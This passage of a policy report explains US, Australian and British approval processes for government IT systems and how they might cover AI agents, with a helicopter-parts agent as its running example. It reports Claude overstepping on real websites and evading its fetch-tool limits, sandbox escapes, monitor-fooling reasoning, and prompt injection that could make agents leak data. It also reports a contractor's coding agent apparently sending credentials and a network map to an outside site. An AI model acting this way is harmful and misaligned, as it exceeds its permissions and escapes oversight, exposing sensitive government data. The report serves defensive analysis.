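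Anthropic's August practices still allowed internet access for some tests, but the company went further in October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more cases in which Claude overstepped on real websites, including some run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, worked around data restrictions, and evaded limits in its own web-fetching tool. The company judged the effects minimal and the cases much less severe than those it had reported in the summer.

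*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then suspended live web access for its internal evaluations. This removes the risk more reliably than any filter, but it makes the tests less realistic because many customers' agents can browse the web. The suspension also doesn't cover ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, where some of the reported actions took place. Agents doing that work still need outside connections, so somebody has to decide which ones to allow and accept the remaining risk.

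## Authorization to operate in the United States and its allies

In the US government, an authorizing official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, accepts a computer system's remaining risk by signing an authorization to operate (ATO). The system may not run without one. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information, and the agency delegates this duty to its authorizing officials. Contractors can test a system, but they cannot accept the risk on the government's behalf.

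An ATO records that a named official knew of certain weaknesses in a system and judged the mission worth the risk. It does not certify that the system is secure. Carroll (2026) stresses in *Outpaced*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the official approves a combination of people, procedures and technology for a particular mission. If another unit wants the same agent for a different job, it needs a separate ATO.

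Officials follow the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which NIST designed for federal agencies. After some preparation, the six steps are to categorise the system, select security controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it.

### Finding an official and drawing a boundary

If the Air Force wanted to offer the helicopter-parts agent to 400 logistics officers as a service on an unclassified military cloud, the programme manager would first have to find an official with the authority to approve it. The Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each responsible for an area such as aircraft, logistics or enterprise IT, and the agent could fall under any of those three. No central directory lists these officials. At least one Pentagon programme ran into a backlog of more than a year, according to Carroll. Some managers look for the official who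 seems to demand the least paperwork, a practice known as "authorizing official shopping".

The manager also draws the system's boundary around what this ATO will cover, which is the agent's runtime, memory and credentials and the virtual machine for its scripts. The orders database, the mail system and the cloud platform stay outside because other officials have already approved them under separate ATOs, but the manager describes each connection to them.

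The language model could go inside or outside the authorization boundary. If the cloud company already offers it as an approved service, leaving it outside saves a lot of work. But the authorizing official would then rely on someone else's assessment of the part that chooses the agent's actions. That assessor probably looked at how the company protects the model's servers, and had no reason to ask what the model would do with access to a mailbox.

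A control is a single security requirement, such as keeping logs or locking the server room. When the cloud platform already meets a control, the agent's team can inherit it by citing the platform's approval. For software designed to run on one of the government's approved platforms, inheritance can satisfy more than 80% of the required controls. If 300 controls applied to the parts agent, its team would have fewer than 60 left to meet. These would include nearly everything specific to an agent, such as which orders it may change and whether a person checks its e-mails before they go out.

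### Categories and controls

To categorise the agent, the manager rates the harm that could follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each rating is low, moderate or high. In a civilian agency the highest of the three sets the level for the whole system:

level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The parts agent might rate moderate for confidentiality, because the order list is controlled unclassified information (CUI), and moderate for integrity, because a false order could ground a helicopter. Availability could be low, since the officers could go back to phoning suppliers. The overall rating would then be moderate, so the agent would start from NIST's moderate baseline, even for the controls that protect availability.

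National security systems follow CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the interagency Committee on National Security Systems. The instruction keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate, which gives 27 possible categories, compared with three under the civilian rule. Ready-made sets of extra controls, called overlays, cover special cases such as classified data.

It is debatable whether the parts agent is a national security system. The legal definition includes systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, but excludes routine business systems, such as those for logistics. A squadron commander whose helicopters cannot fly without the parts may still consider the agent critical, and Carroll notes that commanders naturally tend to see their own systems that way. If the agent is a national security system, it needs an IL5 cloud, which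 costs more than an IL4 cloud, though both may hold CUI. Most programmes that need a separate development environment build it to IL5 as a precaution, because moving up halfway through is more disruptive than starting there.

The manager then selects controls from SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that also covers cross-domain devices. It lists more than 1,000 controls, several hundred of which apply to most military and intelligence systems. For the parts agent, these would include limiting each program's access to what its job requires, recording important events, protecting the system's boundary and controlling configuration changes. NIST intends each organisation to tailor the list, but according to Carroll, some officials care about a subset that they rarely write down, so programmes have to guess what is in it. Other officials want every applicable control in place before they will sign.

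### From evidence to signature

Implementing the controls means building them and collecting evidence that they exist, such as scan results, access policies and descriptions of procedures. An assessor then checks the evidence. Carroll found that assessments range from a phone call to a physical audit. In her hypothetical example, a programme for AI-controlled drones, the assessor has one or two weeks to read the documents, interview staff and compare the system with its description.

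Few assessors are ready to evaluate AI systems. Some still demand paperwork about physical hardware for systems that run in a cloud. Judging how a model was trained or how it reaches decisions takes different skills from completing an RMF package, and some of the usual evidence cannot exist. For example, nobody could give the assessor a complete list of the conditions under which the parts agent will send an email.

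The official receives a description of the system and its controls, the assessor's report, and a list of unrepaired weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. An ATO can last up to three years, though many last only one, sometimes because the programme's funding is secured for only that long.

One official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, and so tends to judge a system by whether its paperwork is complete and looks familiar rather than by whether it is secure. Officials also have an incentive to delay, because they may have to answer for approving a system that hackers later enter, whereas until recently nobody could hold them to account for the consequences of waiting.

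Monitoring begins after the official signs the ATO and continues for the life of the system. The team must track changes, check that the controls still work and report to the official. This has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll calls it one of the least consistently followed parts of the RMF. Most officials review the system again only when the ATO is about to expire.

### Four settings with different rules

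| Setting | What sets the requirements | Who signs the ATO |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian cloud | FedRAMP class for the cloud service; low, moderate or high for the agency's own system | An official in each agency that uses it |
| Defence cloud | Impact level | An official in the military service or command |
| National security systems | CNSSI 1253 | An official in the organisation responsible for the system |
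| Intelligence | ICD 503, a directive from the Director of National Intelligence, with categories and controls from CNSSI 1253 | An official with authority from the intelligence community |

These settings overlap. A version of the parts agent that handled secret data would need an IL6 cloud and controls from CNSSI 1253. If it also read sensitive compartmented information, the closely held category that includes most raw intelligence, it would need a second ATO from an intelligence official under ICD 503. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, that approval on the Army's office network does not carry over to devices in the field, which need their own assessment.

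FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews a commercial cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result. Each agency must still sign its own ATO for the system it builds on that service. Many people misunderstood this, so in 2026 the programme replaced the term "FedRAMP authorization" with "certification", according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. It also replaced its low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D, and added an entry-level Class A.

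The military services have trouble reusing one another's assessments. An Army official who wants to reuse the Air Force's assessment of the parts agent must first learn that it exists, which is difficult because officials cannot search one another's files. The Air Force official must then grant access, and the Army official may prefer different controls and forms. Programmes often give up and start a new package, copying in the old documents by hand.

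### Product evaluations

A supplier may advertise its product as certified when the certificate covers only a component. Three schemes matter most here.

FIPS 140-3 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the two governments issue a certificate at one of four security levels. The certificate shows that the module implements approved encryption properly. It does not cover what an agent sends or to whom, so a certified module will still encrypt the order list if the parts agent follows an injected instruction and sends it to an outsider.

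Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls and operating systems. A laboratory checks the product against a stated set of requirements, often a protection profile like the one the NSA once published for separation kernels. Many countries accept one another's certificates up to a certain level of rigour. A certificate covers a particular version in a particular configuration, so it no longer applies if the buyer switches on a feature that the laboratory left off.

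The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme comes closer to approving a system. It publishes designs in which agencies protect classified data with two independent layers of commercial encryption, so a flaw in one product does not expose the data. With such a design, an officer could reach a secret network from a laptop over an ordinary internet connection. The agency picks products from the NSA's list, builds to the published design and registers the result. The design protects the connection, but an authorizing official still has to approve what runs at each end.

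FedRAMP has loosened its rule on encryption. It used to treat all federal data in a cloud service as sensitive, but now expects FIPS 140 modules only where the data is actually sensitive. Providers must document where they use the modules, and each agency decides whether that is enough. This reduces unnecessary work, but the agency has to know what data its agent will send. In October 2026 FedRAMP proposed further changes to the rules on cryptographic modules.

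### How long approval takes

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that an authorization to operate can take as long as two years. Courtney describes three to six months or longer as routine. Both could be right, because programme managers count from the award of the contract, while officials count from the day they receive a complete package.

Carroll searched public and internal government records for reliable figures on approval times and found none for the whole process or any step of it. Her most specific number comes from a cybersecurity company's internal survey of 20 projects, which found timelines of up to 36 months. More than half of the projects lost time waiting for passwords or access to a website. Every timeline longer than a year was attributed at least partly to unclear or inaccessible requirements. The sample is small and the company sells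 help with the process, but other evidence also points to problems with requirements. In 2021, congressional auditors found that three of the five weapons programmes they examined had signed contracts without specifying the cybersecurity requirements.

Carroll estimates from interviews with people who do this work that programmes seeking a first ATO spend a disproportionate share of the time finding an official, getting access to the right forms and arguing about categories, before they have built any controls. Claims of an "ATO in a day" come from programmes that already have an official, a secure platform and automated tests.

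Delays in approval can also be dangerous. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for approval. This is one person's account from a podcast, with no details that anyone could check. Even without this example, delay is a risk because security patches can also be held up.

### AI agents that write the documents

The War Department is piloting AI agents that automate parts of the ATO process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Stanley wants generative AI to do compliance tasks that now require people to "type out massive pages of documents every time". No results are public yet.

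Agents could save time on authorization paperwork, since much of it involves describing the same system on several forms, which models do well. But a busy official may take a complete package as a sign that the team was careful. That sign is already weak, and it becomes worthless if an agent can produce a complete package for any system. A model may also describe a control that the engineers planned but never built. An agency could reduce this risk by having the agent fill in forms from live configuration data, so that a missing control shows up as a gap.

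Carroll would go further in using AI. Once a system meets a short published list of critical controls, she wants the official to have AI agents attack it continuously instead of working through the remaining controls as a checklist. An advantage of her plan is that it tests the system itself, whereas most assessments now test its description. She concedes that the AI might be wrong and that people might trust it too readily. The results would also need close protection, because a collection of weaknesses in many military systems would be very useful to an enemy.

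### Reform at the Pentagon

Since 2018 the Pentagon has allowed some programmes a continuous ATO. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, got the first one. The official approves the team and its pipeline (the automated sequence that builds and tests each new version), and the team can then release updates without seeking approval again. Criteria from 2024 require continuous monitoring of the controls, active cyber defence and modern development practices. A team must still get an initial ATO in the ordinary way.

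In September 2025 the department announced a broader change, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation and a focus on critical controls. It departs less from the RMF than the announcement suggested. *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the department's chief information officer (CIO), assigns every step of the RMF to one of the new phases. For example, categorising and selecting controls are part of design, and the authorization signature is part of onboarding. The department's instruction on the RMF was still on the CIO's list of policies in 2026.

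Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's current chief information officer, told a conference in Baltimore that the overhaul of the Risk Management Framework (RMF) and the authorization to operate (ATO) was already under way, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*. In August 2026 she approved the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that promotes reuse and took effect on 8 September.

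Congress has tried to change the incentives through its defence act for fiscal year 2026, which requires deadlines for ATO decisions across the department, a way to appeal delays, and written reasons when an official misses a deadline. Carroll considers it the only reform that holds officials accountable for delays. The act does not bind the intelligence agencies, so the second ATO for an agent that reads raw intelligence could still take as long as before.

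### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP has changed its process more than the Pentagon has. Its older process, Rev5, mainly reviews paperwork at a single point in time. The new one, 20x, requires providers to show through measurable indicators that their protections are working and to keep that evidence current. FedRAMP opened 20x to all cloud providers in the summer of 2026, as its *Propelling Change* (2026) announced. It will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will last until at least the end of 2028.

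AI companies were among the first to use FedRAMP 20x. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* that the search company Perplexity had received the first full certification in Class C, the successor to the moderate level. Perplexity can now provide its service, which includes live web search, to the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture. ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the earlier pilot, Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B, and Anthropic had applied. Nearly 100 products were in the queue. Nobody yet had a 20x certification in Class D, the successor to the high level, for which FedRAMP published draft pilot requirements in October.

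About two dozen people run FedRAMP on an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. The General Services Administration, which houses the programme, replied that oversight is now stronger than before.

ProPublica's main example predates 20x. In 2020 FedRAMP began to review GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data, and asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypts and decrypts data. In more than four years, reviewers never got the detail they wanted, even for e-mail. Two firms that Microsoft had hired as independent assessors privately told FedRAMP that they could not get complete information either. An internal report in late 2024 described a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved the product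 anyway, with a warning to agencies, largely because much of the government was already using it.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for such diagrams. In its own account, Microsoft describes a review that lasted several years, with sustained oversight.

The review was extremely slow, although the case is often taken as a warning against haste. It failed because agencies could use the product during the review, which made refusal more disruptive every year. Live indicators would have helped only partly. They can show that a particular connection is encrypted, but the reviewers wanted to know everywhere the data was unencrypted, and finding that out requires someone to understand the design. The same problem could arise with AI services if agencies come to depend on them during a pilot.

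### Australia and Britain

Australia's process closely resembles the American one. The Australian Signals Directorate publishes the Information Security Manual (ISM), a catalogue of controls that it revises several times a year. The steps run from defining the system to monitoring it, and an authorising officer accepts the remaining risk. For systems classified up to secret, this officer is normally the organisation's chief information security officer or a delegate. For top-secret systems, it is the head of the Directorate or a delegate, so someone outside the agency that wants the system makes the final decision.

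The Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP) provides assessors to check the controls. The Directorate vets individual assessors, many of whom work for private firms. They may assess systems up to secret, but their reports do not approve a system for use. Until 2020 the Directorate also kept a list of cloud services it had certified. It then closed the list and left each agency to read the assessor's report and decide for itself. Cloud companies hire and pay their IRAP assessors, as they do with assessors in the United States, which creates the same conflict of interest that troubled FedRAMP's reviewers.

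Britain's defence ministry has moved further from the American model. Under its old accreditation process, a security specialist outside the project approved each system before use. In 2023 the ministry began to replace this with Secure by Design, which requires a project's owners and delivery team to identify cyber risks from the start and manage them until the system is retired. Projects no longer need a final certificate under this approach. The senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the whole project, is also accountable for its security.

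The British approach suits software that changes often, because a team that gives the parts agent a new tool can assess the risk at once, without joining a queue. But the person responsible for the project's security is also responsible for its deadline. The Pentagon separates the two jobs so that cost and schedule do not override security, and this separation leads to the delays that Carroll describes. The British approach therefore needs people outside the project who are able and willing to challenge its owner.

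### Approving something that keeps changing

In January 2026 War Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. An authorization to operate (ATO) that takes three to six months cannot meet that target. Hegseth argued in his memorandum that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Courtney, who examines the memorandum, objects that the board only deals with obstacles one at a time, after they have caused a delay.

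Even a much faster ATO would describe the system as it stood on one day. For most software this is tolerable, since the program does the same things until somebody installs a new version. The parts agent can change in ways that the approved description would not show:

| Change | What the system's records show | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | A new version number | Anything the agent does |
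| Edited standing instructions | A changed file, if the team tracks it | Which tasks it accepts and when it asks a person |
| A new tool | A new connection or permission | What it can reach |
| A supplier alters a tool that it hosts | Often nothing | What the agent reads and what its requests do |
| A note saved to memory | No change of configuration | Later sessions, perhaps for other users |
| A new e-mail from a supplier | No change of configuration | The current task, if the e-mail contains an injection |

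The RMF requires a new review after a "significant" change, but Carroll found no precise definition of "significant". A new model seems to qualify under any reading. A strict reading might also include a one-sentence edit to an agent's standing instructions, but reviewing every such edit for hundreds of systems would take up all of an official's time.

A continuous ATO partly addresses this, because the pipeline can run tests whenever the team changes the model, the instructions or a tool. But these tests are weaker evidence for a model than for ordinary software, because they only sample the model's behaviour. The pipeline also does not run when the agent saves a note or reads a message.

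The official could instead approve the limits around the agent and allow the agent itself to change. The ATO would fix the agent's credentials, its permitted connections and the gateway that checks its messages, and the official would accept the risk of the worst that any agent could do within those limits. If the parts agent can only send order forms to listed suppliers, the worst case is a batch of bad orders and the leak of any information that can be put in a form, and replacing the model hardly changes that. But an agent that can write freely to anybody could leak everything it can read, so the official would still be relying on the model to behave well.

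Limits of this kind work only while the agent cannot break them. The escapes in Dinaburg's test suggest that a virtual machine that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, and the UK AI Security Institute's open internet connection also became more dangerous as models improved. An official who approves the limits should therefore treat a large gain in a model's hacking ability as a significant change, even if the tools, instructions and permissions stay the same.

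## The first official rules for AI agents

An official who approves limits around an agent but lets the agent itself change must still decide what those limits should be. The official documents on this subject are recent and so far consist of advice, unfinished drafts and a law requiring the Pentagon to write rules.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026) is the most detailed of these rules. CISA, America's civilian cyber security agency, released it on 1 May with the NSA, the Australian Signals Directorate and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

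### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks of agents into five categories, with examples of each:

- Privilege: a calendar assistant needs to see one person's meetings, but the organisation lets it see everyone's.
- Design and configuration: a customer support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up, and relies on the answer from then on. An attacker who compromises a scheduling tool attached to the agent can use account functions that should need a new check for every request.
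- Behaviour: an agent that installs security patches can write to most of the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them.
- Structure: agents keep handing one another an ambiguous task until the system runs short of resources. Some start to invent results, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious tool that feeds harmful instructions back to the group.
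- Accountability: several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong. Each made part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, so nobody can establish which one caused the error.

The categories overlap. The patching agent obeyed a harmful request, which is a fault of behaviour, but it could delete the logs only because it had more access than patching requires. An official can check an agent's access much more easily than its behaviour.

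### What the agencies advise

The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains so that a failure in one does not spread. They also suggest dividing work between agents that read and agents that act, with strict controls on what passes between them. In the helicopter-parts example, one agent could read the suppliers' e-mails but have no tools, while another could change the orders but never see an e-mail. An injected instruction would then reach an agent that could do very little with it. Messages between the two agents are safer in a fixed format than in prose, as they are at a guard.

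Each agent should have its own identity, backed by its own cryptographic keys. The organisation should keep a registry of its agents, refuse access to any agent or key not listed in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

Credentials should expire when the job ends, and an agent should present fresh proof of its identity before every privileged request. A credential stolen from the parts agent on Monday would then be useless on Tuesday.

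The agencies want organisations to log prompts, tool requests, memory use, and the model's reasoning and actions. Agents should have no write access to the logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. Either rule would have saved the firewall logs. The agencies concede that the logs can become so large and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find. The model's reasoning is also an unreliable record, as Anthropic's tests of its monitors showed. The agencies advise comparing an agent's reports with independent system records, which is a partial remedy.

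The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples are resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network. The last would cover every e-mail the parts agent writes to a supplier. If the agent wrote twenty a day and the officer spent half a minute on each, approval would take only ten minutes a day. But almost all the e-mails would be harmless, so the officer would soon approve them without reading them. *Back to the Future*, a paper by two identity specialists at NIST, compares this to an attack in which somebody sends login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "allow".

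None of this advice is binding. The agencies write that organisations "should" do these things, set no deadlines or penalties, and disclaim liability for any loss from relying on the document. An item becomes compulsory only when somebody with authority adopts it. For example, an American authorizing official could make separate agent identities a condition of an ATO. The same official could approve an agent that follows none of the advice, if it met the required controls.

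### Low-risk tasks and classified networks

The War Department announced its classified-network agreements on the same day that the agencies published their advice to limit agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

The six agencies say they are cautious mainly because the evidence about agents' security is weak. They consider current tests too sensitive to small changes in wording and too far from real conditions to validate an agent's security reliably. Until tests and standards improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

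The Pentagon counters that delay is dangerous too. In a January memorandum, which Courtney quotes, War Secretary Hegseth calls the adoption of military AI "a race". Defence officials have argued that American forces need AI to make decisions faster than their opponents, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Under Hegseth's memorandum, officials are also to review the funding of any military exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI.

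The guidance is about systems that take actions, so it does not cover a model that only summarises reports on a secret network. That removes part of the conflict. But the memorandum also sets up a project called Agent Network to develop agents for battle management and decision support, which is not low-risk work. The NSA, which signed the guidance, had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos a few weeks earlier, and finding flaws in classified systems is a sensitive task.

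The guidance is not entirely consistent either. The agencies acknowledge in the opening lines that agents already support critical work in defence. They later recommend that several agents approve any moderate-stakes action and that a person also approve any high-stakes one. Organisations that kept to low-risk tasks would have little use for this advice. The limit to low-risk tasks makes more sense as a starting point, since the agencies also recommend widening an agent's access in phases as evaluations justify it.

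The two positions therefore differ mostly over what has to happen before access widens. The agencies want test results at each phase, but Hegseth's 30-day target for new models leaves little time for phased testing. The Pentagon's approach would be easier to defend if the department had strong internal oversight. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that the office responsible for the safe use of AI had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department. The January strategy had also changed the department's definition of "Responsible AI" to include using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

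### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST's catalogue of security controls already applies to a federal agency's AI agents, because they are software on a government system. But NIST wrote the catalogue for software in general, so an assessor has to work out what each control means for a program that chooses its own actions. In August 2025 NIST began a project called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to write overlays that explain how the controls apply.

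Like the overlays for classified data, each of these is to be a set of controls and guidance adapted from a standard baseline, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. An overlay's writers can add or modify controls, explain how to apply them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For instance, the catalogue might require an organisation to end a session after a period of its choosing, and an overlay for agents could set that period at ten minutes.

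NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes five planned overlays, two of them for agents. The single-agent overlay covers a system that plans and acts towards complex goals with limited human supervision. One example in the concept paper is an office assistant that makes calendar entries, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. The multi-agent overlay covers agents that coordinate their actions. The other three overlays cover generative AI, predictive AI (such as software that ranks job applicants) and the developers of AI systems.

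Neither agent overlay exists yet, even as a public draft. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists the 2025 concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive overlay from January 2026. The latest update, on 20 October, changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS because an executive order had directed agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The finished overlays will not be compulsory in themselves. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

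### An agent's web access, control by control

If the parts agent runs on an unclassified network and needs to look up delivery dates on suppliers' websites, several controls in the existing catalogue apply.

| Control | What it requires, in brief | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Give a program only the access its task needs | Nobody can list in advance every site the task will need |
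| SC-7, boundary protection | Control traffic at the network's edge, for example by blocking sites that are not on a list | A listed site can carry an outsider's instructions, and a search term can carry data out |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Detect and block malicious code | An injected instruction is ordinary prose |
| SI-10, information input validation | Check that inputs are valid | A page can be perfectly valid and still hostile |
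| AC-4, information flow enforcement | Enforce rules on where information may go | The agent can rephrase a sensitive fact so that a filter no longer recognises it |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Record what happened, when, where and under whose identity | The record shows the agent's request but need not show which page prompted it |

The controls are still worth having. A short list of permitted sites under SC-7 would keep the agent away from most of the internet, and so from most attackers. But these controls mainly depend on who is asking, where the traffic is going and what a file looks like. They do not normally depend on what the agent has just read, which is what matters in an injection.

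An overlay could add that. Under AC-4, for example, it could require the runtime to switch off the agent's e-mail and ordering tools as soon as the agent opens an outside web page, and to keep them off until a new session starts without any of the page's text. An assessor could test this rule without knowing anything about the model. The rule would also be inconvenient, because an agent that found a new delivery date online could not enter it in the order. Someone would have to copy the date across, or engineers would have to build a small program that accepted only a date.

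### Giving an agent its own identity

NIST has a separate project on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed building and documenting working examples with commercial products. They limited the project to agents that an organisation runs itself, excluding those from untrusted sources.

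The work is needed because people often share their own passwords with agents. If the parts agent logs in as the officer, the logs will list the officer as the person who changed an order, even if the agent did it. Agents also tend to use long-lived keys, which work for anyone who copies them. According to NIST, these keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Existing standards can correct much of this. SPIFFE gives a running program its own cryptographic identity. OAuth, a standard for delegating access, lets a service issue a token that defines what its holder may do, and extensions can narrow those permissions and tie the token to one holder's key. The parts agent could receive a ten-minute token to read one squadron's overdue orders on the officer's behalf. The logs would then show both the agent and the officer, and a thief who copied the token could not use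 it without the key.

None of this stops prompt injection, because the agent's identity is still genuine and its token still valid. The token only limits which orders the agent can leak. Booth and colleagues raise three questions without answering them: how an agent might convey the intent of an action, how to set least privilege for a program whose actions are hard to predict, and how to judge the sensitivity of facts that an agent has combined, an aggregation problem that also affects guards.

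It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project has since published a summary of the responses and a website for its materials. It was still asking for comments in the autumn, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It has not yet published the practical guide it is meant to produce.

### What Congress ordered

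The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, does impose duties, though it imposes them on the Pentagon and leaves the Pentagon to write the detailed rules. Its main provisions on AI security are these:

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its current practices and their gaps | 31 August 2026 |
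| 1513 | Write a security framework for the AI it buys, and make contractors follow it | None for the framework; a progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1515 | Add AI to its cybersecurity training | 18 December 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models | June 2026, with major systems assessed by 2028 |

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) lists the threats that the policy must address, including prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage and tampering with models. It does not mention agents, but a policy that dealt properly with prompt injection would have to address the parts agent's main weakness.

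*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is more demanding and would require contractors to protect the most capable AI systems much as they would a national security system. Congress also told the department to weigh this protection against how much it would slow AI down, so the dispute over speed will continue within the framework.

There is no public confirmation that the department has delivered the policy, the August report or the June update. It may have done so, since reports to the armed services committees often stay unpublished. Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion article, noted that the deadline for the update had passed but did not say whether Congress had received it. Congress wanted the framework to extend existing schemes such as the department's certification programme for contractors' cybersecurity, but the Pentagon suspended the next phase of that programme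 on 13 July, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

In November an official announced that AI would become a required part of training for all the department's cybersecurity roles (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). The official did not link this to the act, and section 1515 applies more broadly, to the whole armed forces and civilian staff. The cyber workforce of about 240,000 is 24,000 people short, which will make any new security policy harder to carry out.

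Two other provisions directly concern isolation. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1534 creates a task force to set standard requirements for AI sandboxes, the isolated environments in which the department trains and tests AI. After the escapes of summer 2026, an egress test before every run would be an obvious requirement. Section 6603 requires policies on using publicly available models in classified environments, including standards for testing those models.

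It is uncertain how strict the resulting rules will be. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, warned that the assessment framework under section 1533 might focus less on safety than its text suggests, given the emphasis on speed. For the next defence act, the House Armed Services Committee has proposed both a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

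In October two senators, Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, proposed a bill aimed at the suppliers. Companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon about serious security incidents within 72 hours, and about worrying behaviour by their models within seven days of judging it material, according to Vincent. They would also have to disclose cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. Such reports could warn the Pentagon about faults that appear in commercial use. The Pentagon would learn much less from them about agents on classified networks, because a supplier in Anthropic's position cannot see what its model does there.

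## A contractor's coding agent on the Pentagon's unclassified network

Official advice on agents mostly assumes an organisation knows which agents it is running. On 29 October 2026 Vittoria Elliott reported in the technology magazine WIRED that a contractor's personal AI agent had run on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, for two months before anyone identified it. The contractor worked for the consulting firm Accenture and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

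### What WIRED reported

The incident happened earlier in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026), which summarises WIRED's article in detail. The reported sequence was roughly this:

1. The contractor had access to a central system that several intelligence agencies use. It holds controlled unclassified information (CUI), a category that can include details of nuclear submarine propulsion and of weaknesses to chemical and biological terrorism.
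2. The contractor linked the system to a personal Claude Code account and gave the agent their own login credentials, so that it could write code and start cloud servers automatically. The agent then had administrative access and could get around the security controls of the normal login.
3. The agent wrote code and saved it into the system on the contractor's behalf.
4. The agent needed the internet for its work. While using it, the agent appears to have sent the contractor's credentials, some passwords and a map of NIPRNet to a third-party website.

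WIRED withheld the website's name to avoid exposing the system further. NIST had already rated the site high risk, because hackers might use a flaw in it to plant instructions that make a coding agent steal credentials. According to 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a Chinese news report on the WIRED article, a source told WIRED that it is unclear what happened to the data afterwards or whether the website's owner still has it. Nobody has reported that hackers used the flaw or the credentials.

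### How strong the evidence is

WIRED relied on anonymous sources and hedged its claim about the leak with "appears". Constantin (2026) noted in *Accenture contractor's Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* that The Next Web had not independently verified the report. The other accounts repeat the same report, so they do not add confirmation.

Accenture said that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit" and that it had met its legal and contractual obligations. It did not say who had investigated. When WIRED pressed the company, it did not dispute that something that could be called an incident had happened. The defence department would not comment on the status of its networks. Anthropic pointed to its usage policy, which forbids customers from bypassing authentication or monitoring without authorisation.

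Accenture could have given the same answers if the contractor did connect the agent and the company decided that no serious harm had followed, or if WIRED's sources got important details wrong. Nothing made public since seems to settle the matter.

WIRED noted that defence staff are currently barred from using Claude, but "earlier this year" could mean before or after the ban. In early March, the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could force other contractors to stop using Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). The date makes little difference for security, because a personal account with any other company's model would have created the same problem.

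### The duty to report within 72 hours

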